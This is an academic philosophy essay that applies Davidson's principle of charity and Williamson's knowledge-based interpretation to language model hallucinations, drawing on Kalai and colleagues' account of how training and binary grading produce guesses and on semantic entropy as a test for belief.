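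The presumption of truth allows for many mistakes. Any single belief may be false, and an interpreter will often have to find a speaker wrong about one thing in order to find them right about others. *The Method of Truth in Metaphysics* (Davidson 2001) argues that error can be local but never massive or total. A few invented book titles therefore don't undermine the presumption, though they would if they were typical of everything the model believed.

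### Whether beliefs can be counted

The philosopher Paul Saka objects that "most beliefs are true" makes no sense, because beliefs can't be counted. Suppose someone believes that a bridge opened in 1850, when it really opened in 1890. They presumably also believe that it didn't open in 1700, or in 1701, and so on, which gives them many true beliefs about the bridge. But they also believe that it was open by 1851, by 1852 and by 1853, all of which are false. Whether most of their beliefs about the bridge are true therefore depends on which ones we choose to count.

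Davidson concedes that there is "no useful way to count beliefs". He prefers to say that a belief is presumably true if it fits with a significant mass of the subject's other beliefs. This avoids counting, but "significant" is imprecise.

Saka also argues that true beliefs need not outnumber false ones, even if we could count them. He thinks that if we attribute beliefs only to make a system intelligible, mostly or even entirely false beliefs could do this. The claim about mostly false beliefs is easier to accept. A tourist who mistakes a film set for a real town has many false beliefs, and we can still predict that they will try to buy bread at the bakery. But the prediction also relies on the tourist knowing what bread is and how doors work. If their beliefs about those things were false too, it is hard to see what we could predict.

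One could apply charity to each word separately instead of totalling the true sentences a speaker accepts. An interpretation would then be acceptable only if, for every word, enough of the accepted sentences containing it were true. This seems too strict. Some philosophers deny that numbers exist, and if they are right, their opponents accept many false sentences about numbers. Yet the two sides understand each other.

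The stricter rule would also misdescribe hallucinations. When a model invents a life for an obscure bridge engineer, nearly every sentence with the engineer's name in it may be false. We still know what the model means by "born", "prize" and "bridge", because it uses those words correctly elsewhere. The engineer's name is harder to interpret. If the model's sentences are true of nobody, and its training data contained nothing about the engineer, the only link to a real person may be that the user typed the name.

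### Maximising knowledge instead of truth

Timothy Williamson proposes that an interpreter should maximise how much the subject *knows*, instead of how much of what it believes is true. He thinks Davidson's version favours the wrong interpretations. For example, it would favour one on which Stone Age people assented to many truths of quantum mechanics, if this happened to suit the structure of their language. Williamson's version would not favour that interpretation on these grounds, because Stone Age people had no way of knowing any quantum mechanics.

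The proposal also handles Grandy's party example. Paul can see the man with the martini glass but knows nothing about the philosopher in the garden. An interpreter gains no knowledge by taking Paul's remark to be about the man in the garden, even though that reading would make the remark true.

The difference between maximising truth and maximising knowledge matters most for a language model when it makes a lucky guess. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday, answers 4 May, and happens to be right. An interpreter who maximises truth has a reason to credit the model with a belief about the date, but one who maximises knowledge does not. Both would credit it with the belief that Paris is the capital of France. The knowledge version therefore seems to better explain what is wrong with a hallucination, which is that the model has no source for the answer, whether or not the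 answer is true.

### One invented dissertation

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered that it was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed in 2002. DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, university and year. None of the chatbots got the title or year right.

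An interpreter could read GPT-4o's answer in four ways. It might express a false belief about the title. It might be a guess, made with little confidence. It might express no belief at all. Or GPT-4o might have treated the question as a request for a plausible title, in which case the answer was a good one. The readings lead to different expectations about what GPT-4o would do next:

| Reading | Asked again in new conversations | Told that a wrong answer costs more than "I don't know" |
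|---|---|---|
| False belief | The same title | Still gives the title |
| Guess | Different titles | Says "I don't know" |
| No belief | Different titles | No systematic change |
| Request for plausible text | Different titles | Stops inventing, since the user clearly wants the real title |

Charity counts against attributing the false belief if another reading explains the answer equally well. Reading the answer as a guess fits charity well, because the interpreter can then attribute several true beliefs, such as that Kalai wrote a dissertation and that it was about machine learning, along with a low credence in the title. If the title varies between conversations, the presumption of coherence also favours a guess, since otherwise GPT-4o would have a new belief about the title each time.

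The user asked a plain factual question. Treating it as a request for plausible text would be even more charitable, because it would leave no mistake to explain, but that reading would suit a novelist who wanted a bibliography for a fictional professor. If we applied it to every false answer, we could never catch a model in an error.

Under the principle of humanity, we attribute to GPT-4o the mistake that would be most understandable in its situation, so the interpretation depends on how the error came about. If several websites had listed the wrong title, it would be natural to attribute a false belief, because anyone who relied on those websites would have made the same mistake. If GPT-4o had read about Kalai's research but never seen the title, a guess would be easier to understand.

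### How training produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucinations in two steps, one for each stage of training. They first prove that a model that has only learnt to predict text will normally produce some falsehoods, even if its training text contains none.

The proof compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training source and half are plausible errors chosen at random. We can use the model to take this test by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Leaving out some small corrections, the result is

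$$\text{rate of false output} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of misjudged statements}.$$

A model therefore produces errors wherever it can't tell true statements from false ones. It can learn to recognise spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns. But nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so if the date wasn't in the training data, the model can't distinguish it from the 364 false ones.

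Kalai and colleagues estimate the resulting errors with an idea from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear only once. The chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is then roughly 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, there must be many more that don't appear at all, and we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

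This result applies to models whose probabilities match their training text well, which is the aim of the first stage of training. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program could use a list of stored answers and a calculator to answer the questions they cover, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate.

Post-training could teach a model to do something similar, but Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model with a credence of $p$ in its best answer has an expected score of $p$ if it gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Even guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365. The scoring also favours specific answers, since a vague one such as "some time in autumn" can't earn the point that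 "30 September" might.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 60% confident should expect to lose three points by answering, while one that is 95% confident should expect to gain half a point.

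### How well the guess explains the answer

The effect of grading is good evidence for reading GPT-4o's answer as a guess, because it explains why a model would give a title it doesn't believe and why the title would sound so definite. Students do the same in exams, as Kalai and colleagues point out, so the principle of humanity also favours this reading. Cappelen and Dever held that a wild answer stops counting against a speaker once someone can explain it, and the effect of grading explains this one.

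But the exam comparison doesn't apply to the first stage of the account. A model that has only learnt to predict text will invent birthdays without any reward for guessing, just because dates usually follow the words "was born on". Such a model's errors fit the "no belief" reading equally well.

An interpreter who favours attributing a guess over attributing no belief needs evidence that something in the model distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models' answers and internal activations both carried information about whether the models were likely to be right. This suggests that a model can have a low credence in a title while stating it flatly.

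It is less clear that models guess in order to get a better score. In another test, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in January, June and July, but the correct date is in autumn. A student who was bluffing for marks would have stopped when given that instruction. The models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* likewise kept answering when mistakes carried heavy penalties. So it seems better to attribute to models a habit of guessing than a plan to guess. People can also keep a habit after it has stopped helping them, so this is still an intelligible kind of error.

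### Semantic entropy

A guesser's answers should vary more than a believer's. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced a way to measure this variation, called *semantic entropy*, and in 2024 Farquhar and colleagues applied it to detecting hallucinations. It takes three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with sampling switched on so that its answers can differ.
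2. Group the answers by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together because each implies the other in this context.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

If $p_i$ is the proportion of answers in group $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

measured in units called nats. When every answer means the same, the entropy is zero. If nine answers in ten name one title and the tenth names another, it is

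$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33.$$

If five titles are equally common, the entropy is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. DeepSeek-V3's three dates give $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, the highest possible value for three answers.

The measure is useful to an interpreter because it groups sentences by meaning. If a model expressed one belief in ten different sentences, a program that compared only the words would rate the model as very uncertain.

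Low entropy is a reasonable condition for attributing a specific belief. Someone who names a different title each time they are asked doesn't believe that any of them is right. But high entropy doesn't rule out every belief on the subject. If a model gives ten different birth dates for a person, all in June, it may well believe that the person was born in June. The interpreter should therefore group the answers by day, month or season, depending on which the supposed belief is about.

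A small sample can also mislead. A model that gives a different answer one time in ten will still give ten identical answers about 35% of the time. Repeating the same wording also doesn't test for prompt sensitivity. A model that said yes to every question about the Tagus and the Ebro would have zero entropy on each wording and still contradict itself. Similarly, Xu, Zhao and colleagues found that some perfectly consistent answers collapsed under mild interference.

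### When a model is steadily wrong

Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to look for errors that vary arbitrarily from one answer to the next. The method can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. In a similar case, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered two or three, although the correct answer is one. With only two different answers, the entropy can't exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, well below the figure for the birthday, even though the model was wrong every time in both cases.

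This is a serious weakness in a method for catching falsehoods, but a less serious one in a test for belief. A person with a false belief gives the same wrong answer every time, so low entropy and a wrong answer are what we should expect if a model has a false belief. If a model always gave the same wrong title for Kalai's dissertation, put it in a bibliography and searched a library catalogue for it, an interpreter should say that the model believed this was the title.

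A model can also give consistent answers by default. Suppose it gives 1 January whenever it lacks information about someone's birthday. Its answers about any one such person have an entropy of zero. But if it gives the same date for fifty other obscure people, the interpreter has found a default answer rather than fifty beliefs. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the person as well as repeat the question.

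### Whether the errors are few and local

Models have become more accurate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports significantly fewer hallucinations in GPT-5 but says ChatGPT still produces them. The error rate depends heavily on the question. GPT-5 missed about 17% of the direct questions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and 26% of the reversed ones.

Neither figure is the proportion of GPT-5's beliefs that are false. A failure may be a guess or a refusal rather than a false belief. Test writers also tend to leave out questions that every model gets right, such as whether mothers are older than their children, since these don't help to compare models. A model that gives the wrong name for a celebrity's mother usually gets that question right, along with the fact that the celebrity has a mother and that her name is probably a woman's. Davidson's argument is about this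 background, which most tests don't measure.

For the presumption of truth, where a model's errors fall matters more than how many it makes. On Kalai and colleagues' account, many errors should concern facts that are rare in the training text and follow no pattern. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often. Errors would then occur in every subject, but mostly on topics that are rarely written about. In medicine, for instance, we should expect more errors about a rarely prescribed drug than about aspirin.

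This is local error in Davidson's sense, even though it isn't confined to particular subjects. A model could be wrong about the birthday of every minor nineteenth-century engineer and still know what an engineer is, what a birthday is and roughly when the nineteenth century was. Those beliefs are enough for an interpreter to understand the mistakes. A model that was wrong about common facts as often as rare ones would be much harder to interpret.

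Other errors are popular misconceptions that models repeat from their training text. These errors concern familiar things, so rarity doesn't explain them, and a model may state them consistently. Post-training removes some. Those that remain are among the best candidates for false beliefs, and the principle of humanity allows us to attribute them to a model, because people already held them.

### A believer that learns from text

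Davidson's argument depends on things in the world causing beliefs about them. He describes two people looking at a bird. One asks what it is, and the other says it is a cormorant. Each person's belief has a long chain of causes, including light and activity in the eye. Davidson thinks their beliefs are about the bird because the two chains meet there. He calls this *triangulation*.

A model that has only read about the Tagus has never been in this position. Sentences shaped its weights, so Stoljar and Zhang would conclude that any beliefs it has are about words. But people who had seen or measured the river wrote some of those sentences. If we follow the causal chain back to the river, the model and a user in Lisbon can both have beliefs about the same river.

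On this view, a model's beliefs are mostly true because training passes on many of the writers' beliefs, which are mostly true because the world caused them. The theory behind Kalai and colleagues' work reflects this dependence. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no notion of truth apart from the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that Wikipedia doesn't contain. The definition would therefore count a true statement about what you had for breakfast as a hallucination, but not a false statement copied from Wikipedia.

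A text-only model and its user do respond to one thing together, the conversation itself. If a user writes in Portuguese and the model replies that the message is in Portuguese, the message is both the cause and the subject of the reply. This is the nearest such a model comes to Davidson's simplest cases. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letters in a word in its prompt, even though we might expect few mistakes about the conversation itself. Kalai and colleagues point to the way models process text as tokens rather than individual letters, as in the case of "strawberry". DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out before answering, counted correctly. A charitable interpreter can allow for this kind of mistake, as for someone misreading a sign through frosted glass.

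Learning from text also allows a kind of error that Davidson's argument was supposed to rule out. Suppose a developer swaps the names "Tagus" and "Ebro" throughout the training text. The model will then output that the Ebro reaches the sea at Lisbon. As in Davidson's yawl example, an interpreter can take "Ebro" to be the model's name for the Tagus, which makes the model's beliefs true.

Suppose the developer instead replaces every fact about the two rivers with a random one, and repeats each replacement consistently. The model confidently gives the wrong length, source and cities for both, and no reinterpretation of the names will make its answers true. Davidson might say that it has no beliefs about those rivers. The principle of humanity implies that it has many false ones, the same ones anyone would have after reading nothing else, and this seems to be the better result. We could use these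 beliefs to predict which city the model would choose for a boat trip.

Even this model is right about most things, because the developer changed only the text's claims about two rivers. Its words for length, cities and water still have their usual meanings. If the developer also randomised the facts about everything else, those words would gradually lose any consistent use, and the interpreter would have less and less reason to call the model's output false rather than meaningless.
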